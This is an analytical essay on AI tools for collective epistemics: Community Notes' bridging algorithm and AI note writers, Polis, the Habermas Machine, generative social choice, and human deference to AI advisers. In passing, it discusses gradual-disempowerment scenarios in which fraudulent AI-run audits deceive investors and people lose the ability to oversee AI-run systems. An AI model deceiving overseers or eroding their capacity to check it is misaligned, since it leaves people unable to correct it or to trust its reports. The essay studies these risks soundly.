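Suppose a lie gains a politician 10 units of support and exposure loses them 50. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss is 5, so the politician gains by lying. If fact-checking tools raise the chance to 30%, the expected loss rises to 15 and the politician does better by being honest. But in a society where people care little about lies, exposure might lose the politician only 5, and then they gain by lying even if exposure is certain. Better detection can therefore keep a fairly honest society honest, but it may do little for a cynical one unless people also start to care about what the tools find.

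People also have to use the tools. Forethought notes that they are most valuable when they reach many people, most of whom won't go looking for them. It suggests building them into existing platforms or supplying them to experts, much as weather satellites improve forecasts for people who never see the data. *Some tools for collective epistemics* (Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut, 2026) presented the sketches on an online forum, where one reader replied that browser extensions almost never become popular and that developers had already built systems for annotating the web many times. That reader later found that about 30% of internet users block advertisements, but noted that ad blockers have nearly universal appeal and have had 30 years to spread. Another reader suggested distributing the tools through AI assistants, which people already use.

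### How Community Notes chooses notes

Community Notes avoids the problem of adoption because it is part of a platform that people already use. Twitter, now X, began it in January 2021 as a pilot named Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X selects notes by bridging rather than by popularity. Bridging means ranking content by the approval it gets from people who usually disagree. Twitter introduced it partly to counter rankings that reward engagement and so tend to spread divisive content.

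Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) described the method, which fits a simple model to all the ratings:

predicted rating = overall mean + user term + note term + (user viewpoint × note viewpoint)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The user term is high for people who rate most notes generously. The viewpoints are numbers that the algorithm infers from patterns in the ratings. It doesn't ask anyone about their politics, but in practice the numbers correspond closely to left and right. The note term is the approval that remains after the model accounts for generous raters and shared viewpoints. X shows a note if this term is high enough, and the threshold in its main model has long been 0.40.

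In a simple example, two groups of users rate two notes, one partisan and one bridging. One group has a viewpoint of +1 and the other −1, all user terms are zero, and the overall mean is 0.5. Everyone in the +1 group rates the partisan note helpful, and everyone in the −1 group rates it unhelpful. Everyone in both groups rates the bridging note helpful. The model fits these ratings exactly with the following values.

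| Note | Note term | Note viewpoint | Rating from +1 users | Rating from −1 users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0 | Not shown |
| Bridging | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1 | Shown |

If 90 of 100 raters belonged to the +1 group, the partisan note would have 90% approval and win a majority vote. Its note term would still be zero, because the shared viewpoint explains all of its support.

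The same arithmetic gives each side a near-veto. With these two groups, the note term equals the average of the groups' mean ratings minus 0.5. If a fifth of the −1 users changed their rating of the bridging note from helpful to unhelpful, that group's mean would fall to 0.8 and the note term to 0.4, exactly at the threshold. If any more of them did so, the note would be removed, however accurate it was.

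A note also needs enough ratings. The algorithm includes a fixed penalty that pulls every note term towards zero, and a handful of ratings can't outweigh it. Suppose the penalty has the same weight as two ratings that point to a note term of zero. A note that everyone likes then gets

note term = 0.5 × number of ratings ÷ (number of ratings + 2)

which is 0.36 after five ratings, 0.42 after ten and 0.48 after fifty. The real penalty has a different form, but according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, a note effectively needs at least ten ratings before X will show it and at least five before X will classify it as unhelpful. Until then, its status is "needs more ratings". X publishes the code and the data, so outsiders can check how it reached each result.

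Other platforms have copied the idea. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, Facebook, Instagram and Threads publish notes in the United States, where Meta has ended its professional fact-checking programme. Meta is also testing the system in 16 Latin American countries. Like the original, Meta's system requires agreement between people who have disagreed in the past. Contributors must rate ten notes before their ratings count. Advertisements can't receive notes, and a note doesn't reduce how widely the platform spreads a post.

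### Sharing, belief and delay

Two studies cited by Miller and colleagues provide good evidence that notes reduce sharing. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Chuai and colleagues (2024) found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that users would delete them.

Delay greatly reduces a note's benefit, because the note can affect only later sharing. A note that halves later reposts prevents 40% of all reposts if it arrives after 20% of them have happened, but only 10% if it arrives after 80%. Slaughter and colleagues therefore see faster notes as one of the best ways to reduce the spread of misinformation.

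There is less evidence on whether notes change what people believe. In a survey experiment, Wojcik and colleagues randomly chose who saw notes on posts, and the notes that the algorithm selected did better than the average note. Drolsbach and colleagues (2024) found that people trust a note that explains what is wrong with a post more than a generic warning label. Neither result shows that people remember a correction a month later, or that the public as a whole has become better informed.

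Miller and colleagues report that about four-fifths of human-written notes with at least ten ratings or a settled status remained undecided, while 10.4% ended up as helpful and 9.0% as unhelpful. *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), an analysis of a year of data from X, argues that the features that make the system credible also limit it on polarising and high-stakes subjects. This follows from the arithmetic above, since a correct note about an election will often offend one side. Notes also appear more often on subjects that are easy to check, so a post without a note may be false, disputed or unread by volunteers.

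People can exploit the veto deliberately. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy's drug use and reached helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. The timing suggests the campaign worked but doesn't prove it. Investigators at the Tow Center, a journalism research institute, found at least 20 other cases in which this channel or another made similar appeals.

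Bridging measures agreement, so both sides could approve a note that repeats a mistake they share. This seems to be rare for at least one subject. Allen and colleagues (2024) found that 97% of the notes they examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. But vaccines have a large scientific literature to check against, and the figure predates AI-written notes.

### Notes written by AI

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. Anyone can build one, but X shows an AI writer's notes to raters only after the writer passes automatic tests on 50 trial notes. The tests check things such as whether the links work and whether the notes are abusive. By June 2026, 65 accounts had begun this process, 32 had published a note and 19 were still active. People still rate the notes, and they see a label on those written by AI.

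X also limits how many notes each AI writer can submit. The limit depends on the writer's hit rate, which is

(notes rated helpful − notes rated unhelpful) ÷ all notes

A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. An AI writer that only matched the average human's hit rate of 1.4% could submit about five. The rule stops AI writers from flooding volunteers with poor notes.

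The most productive AI writer is X's own Community Writer, which Miller and colleagues built at SpaceXAI, the company behind X. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings. It was first on 60% of the posts where both it and another writer left a note. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had no human-written note and 30% had no AI-written one, so people and AI mostly cover different posts. Helpful notes per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. These are the company's own figures, and the increase includes human-written notes, so other changes at X may account for some of it.

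The Community Writer begins with posts that users have flagged, for instance by requesting a note or asking X's chatbot Grok whether a post is true. Software predicts which posts could earn a helpful note and discards the rest. Two versions of Grok then research each remaining post and draft notes. Further AI checks reject drafts that seem unhelpful or badly sourced. For example, when the objection is that a photograph comes from another event, the cited page must contain the same photograph. After publication, a program checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

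In June, the system received 682,889 posts from the largest list of flagged posts and kept 116,649 after the first filter. It drafted notes for 76,787 of these and submitted notes on 8,981, of which 946 had a note that reached readers. Half of the posts on this list were more than three hours old when they appeared on it, though a tenth appeared within nine minutes. AI writes notes quickly, but the system still has to wait for users to suspect a post and then for volunteers to rate the note.

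The filters save volunteers' time, but they also make approval the goal of the whole process. Developers trained one of the two Grok models on notes that raters had liked, and the deletion program removes notes that early raters dislike. Approval from opposing sides is a much better proxy for truth than clicks are, because flattering one side doesn't earn it. But a system optimised for this proxy will still tend to avoid true but divisive corrections, and the first filter does discard some posts on which people later write successful notes. On the largest list, the system's coverage of posts with successful human-written notes fell from 73% to 56%.

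### How good the AI's checks are

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) is the best independent test. Most earlier studies judged AI fact-checks outside live platforms. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and used 108,169 ratings to compare its notes with human-written notes on the same posts.

| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
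| Notes | 1,614 | 1,332 |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Shown to readers | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Classified as unhelpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Shown, using only people who rated every note on a post | 2.40% | 1.89% |
| Unhelpful, using the same people | 0.90% | 1.39% |

X showed fewer of the AI notes, but the comparison was unfair to them. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both human and AI notes, two-thirds of the human notes came first. Late notes get fewer ratings, and the penalty then lowers their scores. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher average scores, 0.21 against 0.18. The differences in the last two rows of the table are not statistically significant.

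Individual ratings favoured the AI notes more clearly, but the advantage depended on raters' politics. In one of Li and Bakker's models, AI notes scored about 10 points higher than human notes on a 100-point scale among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 1 point higher among right-leaning raters. This limits how much the advantage helps in a system that requires approval from both sides. The AI notes did best on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources exist, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. That gap is worrying if AI-generated material becomes a larger part of what people need to check.

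These percentages measure whether raters approved of a note, not whether it was accurate. Raters can approve a false note that sounds neutral or reject a true one that annoys them. The 1.12% of AI notes that raters found unhelpful therefore can't be compared with the 3% of vaccine notes that contained mistakes.

People and AI can also work on the same note. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 19,146 versions from the first three months. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and rarely adopted opinions about whether a post deserved a note. The revisions generally made notes more helpful, especially when someone had challenged the draft's main claim. Yet these notes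 reached readers less often than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few volunteers rated them. Most were on posts that had attracted no other note, so they may have had less attention to begin with.

De and colleagues' methods also included a test of how well an AI does a routine research task. They had GPT-5.5 sort volunteers' suggestions into categories and compared its labels with those of two people on 100 examples, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the plainer question of what a suggestion was trying to do, the two people scored 0.88 with each other, and the AI came close, scoring 0.78 with one and 0.85 with the other. On how easily someone could act on the suggestion, which required practical judgement, the people scored 0.95 and the AI only 0.64 and 0.61. This was a small test of sorting text, and finding and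 weighing evidence on an open question is much harder.

### What checking claims leaves out

Claim-checking tools check what people say, but the changes in Christiano's stories are mostly ones that nobody reports. Suppose a city hands its planning applications to AI, then its welfare decisions, then its budget. Each time, officials correctly announce that the system makes fewer mistakes than their staff did. After six years, nobody at city hall can explain the budget or prepare one without the system. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct, because the announcements were true and no official has mentioned the loss of understanding.

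Community Notes also depends on people suspecting that something is wrong, because its AI writers receive only the posts that users have flagged. Someone could post that the city is losing control of its own government, but a bridging algorithm would show no note if people disagreed about it along their usual lines. Clarke lists honest disagreement about whether anything is wrong among the reasons people might fail to take their influence back.

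Provenance tracing and reliability tracking could do more, because they accumulate evidence across many claims. A database of traced sources might show that the share of official figures resting on audits by other AI systems had risen from a tenth to a half. That would be an early sign of the world in Christiano's 2021 story, where investors relied on such audits, some of which were fraudulent. But someone would have to think to ask for that number, and people would still have to debate whether a half was too much.

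## Tools for group deliberation

People who build deliberation tools hope to make debate possible among thousands of people who have never met. Their software has become good at finding statements that a divided group will accept. There is much less evidence that participants come to understand an issue better, or that governments change their policies because of what participants agree on.

### Polis

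Polis is open-source software for large online consultations. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analyses 119 Polis conversations and explains how they work. The organiser writes opening statements, typically about 23, and invites people to take part. Participants see one statement at a time and can agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to a statement, but they can add new ones of up to 140 characters each. Depending on the settings, other participants see a new statement immediately or only after the organiser approves it.

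The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Polis compresses this table into a two-dimensional map that places people who vote alike close together, then sorts the people into two to five groups. Its report shows which statements divide the groups and which have "group informed consensus". *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) defines these as opinions with a high estimated probability of approval both inside and outside any group. Polis therefore uses a form of bridging, as Community Notes does.

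A simple score of this kind multiplies the groups' approval rates, so the size of each group doesn't affect it. A statement with 90% approval in one group and 10% in the other scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while one with 70% approval in both scores 0.49.

The map depends on the software as well as the participants. Polis starts each update of the groups from the previous result, so the outcome depends partly on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations. Neither grouping is necessarily better, but an official who announces that the public has split into three camps may be reporting a split that appeared only because of the order of the votes. Gelauff advises organisers to run their own analysis after voting ends.

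Participation is also brief. The median participant cast 28 votes in a first session of about four minutes, and only about 8.5% of participants are known to have come back for another.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a system that works with written opinions instead of votes on short statements. They built it at Google DeepMind and named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. The members of a small group, usually five people, never talk to each other directly. For each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, the process has five steps:

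1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the software combines the predicted rankings as if they were ballots in an election.
4. Members rank the best drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The models use the criticisms to write and select revised statements, and the members vote again.

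The simulated election uses the Schulze method, which compares drafts in pairs. A draft wins if a majority prefers it to each other draft in turn. If three of five members rank a draft first and the other two rank it last, it wins, even if all five could have accepted a different one. Equal votes therefore don't protect a minority, so protection has to come from the drafting and the criticisms.

In the experiments, the criticisms increased minorities' influence on the group statements. Tessler and colleagues converted the texts into numbers that represented each writer's position and measured how much weight each side had in the group statements. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight was 0.29 in the initial statements. It rose to 0.36 after the criticisms.

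A total of 5,734 people in the United Kingdom took part in the research. The table shows the main tests.

| Test | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI statements against those of human mediators | 439, in 75 groups | Members preferred the AI statement 56% of the time |
| Full process with criticism and revision | 1,692, in 349 groups | Members preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time, and agreement rose by about 8 points |
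| Revision with and without access to the criticisms | 245, in 50 groups | Members ranked statements higher when the AI had seen the criticisms |
| Members rated each other's opinions, with no mediator | 372, in 75 groups | Agreement did not change |
| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200, representative of the UK population | Agreement rose by a similar amount |

The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the first result doesn't show that the AI would beat a professional. The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

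Agreement here means the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. In a group of five with no neutral members, one person changing sides moves this figure by 40 points, so a rise of 8 points is equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that ended unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. After most discussions, though, members said their view hadn't changed.

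AI may not be essential for a group's views to converge. In an exploratory analysis, views also converged in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the AI's. The convergence may come from the procedure, in which a mediator hears each person privately and proposes a statement everyone might accept. The AI's practical advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes.

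The citizens' assembly met for three one-hour sessions in spring 2023. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit stayed the same. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. But the sessions did not include the fact-finding and expert testimony that are usual in a citizens' assembly, so the changes don't show what people would have concluded after hearing evidence.

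### Several statements instead of one

A single statement can hide a lasting disagreement. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead produces a short list of statements that may contradict each other. It uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, to guarantee that the list represents a population fairly.

Suppose five statements are to represent 100 people, with each statement representing 20. Any group of 20 with similar views then has a claim to one statement, but a group of 19 is not guaranteed one. The process first asks a language model for the statement that a group of 20 people would all rate as highly as possible. It assigns the statement to the 20 people who rate it highest, removes them and repeats the procedure with the other 80. If 60 people hold one view and two groups of 20 hold two others, the majority gets three statements and each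 group of 20 gets one.

The formal guarantee, called balanced justified representation, is more modest. If at least 20 people would all rate some possible statement "excellent", at least one of them must get a statement that he or she rates that highly. This holds because all of them are in the pool until the first one leaves, so the model could write the statement they all rate excellent. It would write a different one only if 20 people rated that one at least as highly. The first of them to leave therefore gets a statement he or she rates excellent, though the others may not.

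This proof assumes that the model always finds the best statement and predicts everyone's rating correctly. In a test on opinions about abortion, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Fish and colleagues then collected the views of 100 Americans, produced five statements and showed them to another 100. Of this second group, 84% said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one person rated the match below "well".

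Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, call that version largely a proof of concept. Their own version has a guarantee that still holds, in a weaker form, when the model makes mistakes, and it limits the total length of the list. It also divides the words in proportion to support, because giving every view equal space could mislead readers about how common each one is. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, the majority's view gets nine-tenths of the space.

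Some evidence suggests that people prefer such methods to Polis. Gelauff describes a 2024 randomised trial with a nationally representative sample, in which participants felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory than by one from Polis.

### What authorities did with the results

Polis became widely known after Taiwan's Sunflower Movement used it in 2014 and 2015. It was then one of several tools used in vTaiwan, a public consultation process that considered how to regulate Uber. The Taiwanese government later created a licensed category for taxis booked through apps. More recently, vTaiwan held a consultation on regulating AI, in which Polis identified five opinion groups. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that the online results guided an in-person discussion. The study measured changes in participants' opinions, not what legislators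 did afterwards.

The best-documented recent case is in Warren County, Kentucky, which asked people in and around the city of Bowling Green what they wanted to see there over the next 25 years. From 14 February to 17 March 2025, participants submitted 3,940 ideas and cast 1,034,868 votes, according to WNKY's *What Could BG Be?* More than 7,700 residents took part, according to Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI*. The average participant therefore cast about 130 votes, which covered only about 3% of the ideas.

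Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* describes a consultation in which residents voted through Polis. Sensemaker, a tool from Google's technology incubator Jigsaw, then grouped the ideas by theme, measured agreement on them and wrote a public report. Google says this saved 28 days of work, and that 83% of residents surveyed believed the report would lead to a better plan. Both figures come from the tool's supplier, and the survey didn't measure whether the plan improved.

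The county used the voting results in a planning document, but the projects still need funding. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) describes eight working groups that met monthly and submitted reports, which a consultant and members of a steering committee began to combine into recommendations. Doug Gorman, the head of the county government, told the Bowling Green Daily News (*What Could BG Be?*) that he was pleased to see over 80% support for redeveloping the riverfront. A popular proposal that officials disliked would be a harder test of whether the votes influence their decisions.

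Bowling Green had already held a Polis consultation in 2018, with about 2,000 participants. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Townhall meeting in Kentucky turns tables on polarization*, residents used the results to hold officials to account. The project maintains Polis, so this is not an independent account.

The 2025 consultation inspired a national one, We the People, which began that September with about 2,500 Americans. PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide* reports that the organisers chose five people from every congressional district. The sample may represent the country well, but five people are too few to show a member of Congress what their district thinks. Other governments are adopting the method. Gelauff lists versions of Polis for the British Department for Education in 2025 and 2026 and for a state planning office in Hawaii in 2025.

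### Public input into the rules for AI

Consultations can also be about AI itself. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles for their behaviour. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) used Polis to ask a representative sample of about 1,000 American adults what those principles should be. The researchers chose statements based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand, and trained a model on the resulting constitution.

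*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that this model performed as well as or better than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution. It also points out that the process is a form of majority rule, since the principles most participants choose apply to everyone. According to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle, so the public could vote for a rule without knowing whether the model would follow it.

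Anthropic later adopted one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights, for its Claude 3 models. Participants had proposed and voted on the principles, but the company decided which to keep.

In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to influence generative AI. For *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the teams and found that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions. Moats and Ganguly encourage other kinds of participation, perhaps organised outside the technology industry.

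### Agreement without understanding

These tools can help against a gradual loss of understanding only if people learn something from them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the Habermas Machine gives participants no information and only looks for common ground among people assumed to be informed already. The machine's designers acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. If everyone in a group wrongly believes that city officials still check an AI-written budget, the system could produce a false statement that they all endorse.

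A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that participants often said they had learned about the issue and about other people's views. Self-reported learning is weak evidence, since people can feel better informed when they aren't. The paper also suggests adding an AI assistant that answers factual questions, but warns that it could steer people towards a conclusion.

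AI tools can also improve conversations without bringing people closer to agreement. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in which one person in a divisive online conversation had an AI assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither side's policy positions changed. Measuring only how far opinions converged would have missed these benefits.

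Some agreement is also trivial. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) warns that a widely approved opinion may be something everyone takes for granted, with little bearing on the real dispute. Agreement is common on Polis, where about 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement.

### Who gets heard

Polis has one clear advantage over fact-checking in Christiano's stories, because participants can raise a problem that no official has mentioned. A resident could write, "Nobody at city hall can explain the budget any more." Other people would then have to see the statement, and Polis decides how often to show it with a formula that Gelauff extracted from the code:

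priority = [(1 − p) × a × (E + 1) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here S is the number of votes, a is (agreements + 1) ÷ (S + 2), p is (passes + 1) ÷ (S + 2), and E is larger for statements that separate the groups. The last factor favours new statements. If two statements have the same E, and the first five voters all agree with one and all pass on the other, the second gets 1/1,296 of the first one's priority. The button for passing also means "unsure", and many people will be unsure about an unfamiliar warning, so a few early passes could hide it from nearly everyone else. A bug disabled this formula from March 2025 to July 2026, and during that time Polis chose statements more or less at random.

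Language models create another risk for minorities. The designers of the Habermas Machine note that the models may predict preferences less accurately for people who don't write in standard English, and suggest showing participants the predictions so they can correct them.

Larger groups make errors harder to find, because nobody can easily check whether a statement summarising 1,000 opinions includes some the AI invented. The designers treat this as a problem of scalable oversight, which means finding ways for people to judge AI work they couldn't evaluate unaided. They propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results ten at a time. People could inspect the statements at every level. But if each step simply adopted the majority's view, as few as 216 well-placed people (6 × 6 × 6) could determine the outcome. Random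 seating would make that unlikely, but a 30% minority spread evenly across the tables would lose at every table.

Some critics reject consensus as the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. On this view, optimising for agreement may conflict with people's freedom to work out their positions together. Others object that technical fixes take the politics out of public disputes. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. The Habermas Machine leaves little room for these relationships because its participants never meet.

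The designers reply that common ground doesn't require everyone to hold the same opinion. A group statement can record that members agree on one point and disagree on another, which gives them an agenda for further discussion. This answers part of the objection, but the software still selects statements by predicted approval, so someone has to check that it isn't choosing vague statements over ones that describe a disagreement honestly.

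### Consultations that bind nobody

The Habermas Machine's designers intend its statements to be proposals that people can criticise, revise or reject, not binding policy. This caution is justified because participants could misstate their opinions to influence the result, and nobody knows how often they would do so if the political stakes were real. A binding system would also give considerable power to whoever trained and ran it.

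But if the results aren't binding, participants depend on someone with authority choosing to act on them. In the two-firm example, even if all the workers agreed on a tax on automation, competition would still push both firms to automate. The consultation would matter if a legislator learned from it that people on both sides would accept the tax. Tessler and colleagues argue that institutions often fail to reflect citizens' interests simply because decision-makers lack information about the range of views. Deliberation tools can help with that, but they give citizens no extra leverage over officials who already know what people want and no longer need their support, which is the situation Kulveit and colleagues fear. An authority could reduce this problem by promising in advance to hold a vote on the results or to explain publicly why it rejected them.

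People's limited time is another constraint. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and return as a discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. Many more people could then have a say on many more questions, but they might learn less because their representatives would do the reading and arguing.

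## Whether people learn from the tools or hand over their judgement

An AI representative that reads and argues on someone's behalf may serve their interests well without teaching them anything. Serving them well is therefore not enough to satisfy Premise 4, that people who use the tools keep their own judgement. The premise fails when users show deference, which means acting on a tool's conclusion without being able to assess the reasons for it.

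Take a legislator in a country where AI runs the power grid. The AI decides from minute to minute which power stations run and, in a shortage, whose electricity goes off. She has to vote on a bill to keep three old gas power stations on standby for cold winters. Her advisory tool recommends voting against it, because the country can import electricity from a neighbour whenever it runs short.

A legislator might question the tool until she sees that the decision depends on whether the neighbouring country would have power to spare during the same cold spell. She can then explain her vote, and she knows what would prove her wrong. Or she might just follow the tool's recommendation to rely on imports instead of paying for power stations. If the tool is right, the country saves the cost of the stations. If it is wrong, both countries freeze in the same week, the imports don't come and people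 lose their heating. A legislator who defers votes the same way whether the tool is right or wrong, so she can't tell which it is when she votes.

Whether deferring to a tool that is right counts as success depends on which danger people want to avoid. Finnveden worries mostly about avoidable mistakes, so for him good advice works even if the person following it doesn't understand it. Under premise 1, the danger is that people lose the ability to see where society is heading. A legislator who has blindly followed good advice for ten years has lost some of that ability, even if she voted well. In Christiano's 2021 story, relying on AI goes well until some of the advice turns bad, and by then nobody can tell. So against a gradual danger, deferring to a sound tool counts as success only while somebody would notice if its advice turned bad.

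### The case for deferring

People already defer to experts all the time. Hardly anyone who crosses a bridge could check the engineer's calculations. *Who's in Charge?* does not treat deference or the loss of a skill as harmful in itself. Someone who stops navigating by the stars and uses GPS instead has lost a skill but still gets where they want to go. A patient depends on a doctor who controls the prescriptions and explains the illness, but this disempowers the patient only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers their own interest.

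*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) suggests that AI agents could help people in high-stakes dealings where the other side knows far more than they do. A legislator questioning a grid company's engineers is in that position.

A little understanding can even make decisions worse. Suppose the legislator judges each recommendation for herself and votes the opposite way when she rejects it. Then

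chance of a right vote = r × (1 − f) + (1 − r) × d

where r is the chance that the tool is right, f is the chance that she rejects right advice and d is the chance that she rejects wrong advice. If she always defers, her chance of a right vote is simply r.

| Tool is right | She rejects wrong advice | She rejects right advice | Right votes if she defers | Right votes if she judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
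| 80% | 60% | 5% | 80% | 88% |
| 95% | 60% | 5% | 95% | 93% |
| 99% | 60% | 5% | 99% | 95% |
| 95% | 60% | 1% | 95% | 97% |

A legislator with the abilities in the top three rows does better by deferring to the tool once it is right more than about 92% of the time. As tools improve, a legislator who cares only about voting correctly has less reason to think for herself.

But the calculation covers only one legislator. Suppose 101 legislators each judge correctly 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority will then be right about 98% of the time. If they all follow one tool that is right 95% of the time, each legislator becomes far more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls to 95% because they all make the same mistakes. Real legislators already share many errors, so the loss would usually be smaller, and there might be none. Using several independent tools would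 also reduce the loss.

The calculation also assumes that she knows how accurate the tool is. A tool can have an excellent record on daily electricity demand without having been tested on an extreme winter. If one winter in ten is cold enough to matter, a legislator who serves for eight winters has a 43% chance of never seeing one. In that case, a tool that ignored the neighbour's shortage would look as good to her as one that accounted for it.

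*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) examines the view that people should replace their own reasons with the verdict of a more reliable AI. It grants that the view is appealing but argues that it worsens old problems with deferring to authorities. A doctor who adopts an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features it was based on has no reasons to fall back on if the diagnosis is questioned. A strong record can also make a system seem infallible, and people may find its limits harder to detect than a human expert's.

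*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the word "Epistemia" for the condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that people feel they have an answer without having judged it. This can happen even when the answer is correct, particularly if it arrives in finished form with no sign of uncertainty or conflicting evidence.

### What steering requires

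Defenders of deference can reply that the legislator can steer the grid without understanding it, as long as she can set its goals, contest decisions about it and replace her advisers. She could demand that no household lose power for more than an hour a year, summon the operator after a blackout, and change tools if the advice was bad. Monarchs and ministers have long governed armies and treasuries they couldn't have run themselves.

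Each of these powers takes some knowledge, though less than running a grid. A target for blackouts is a proxy, and an operator could meet it by recording a cut in supply as "voluntary saving". To contest a decision, someone has to suspect that it was wrong. Replacing an adviser does little good if the new tool relies on the same model, or if the legislator can't tell which of the two reasons better.

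When people defer to a human expert, others in society usually know enough to check that expert. A patient can get a second opinion, a licensing board can examine the doctor, and a court can hear from other doctors. The legislator could rely on grid engineers in the same way. Premise 4 therefore requires that enough people, though not every user, keep the skill, including some who don't depend on the tool they are checking. If the engineers also learn their trade from the system that runs the grid, nobody can give the legislator an independent second opinion.

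### Skills after the help is gone

Whether enough people keep their skills depends partly on whether AI supports learning or replaces it. Acemoglu (2026) traces some of the disagreement about AI's effects to this question. If AI's information complements human learning, people can put their effort where it matters most, but if it substitutes for learning, they have less reason to make the effort as AI improves.

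Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested how generative AI affects school pupils' learning. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the randomised trial involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes at a large Turkish high school, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. Some pupils practised with ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and some without AI. All of them then took a test without AI.

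KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse on the test (about 50 instead of 60, for example). According to Knowledge at Wharton, those who used AI were too optimistic about their learning, even the high achievers. The legislator's feeling that she now understands the grid would therefore be poor evidence that she does.

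Adults show a similar effect within minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants a series of fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions, until it was removed without warning before the last three problems. Among the 305 people analysed in the first experiment, those who had used AI solved fewer of these three problems, by 0.45 standard deviations, and skipped more.

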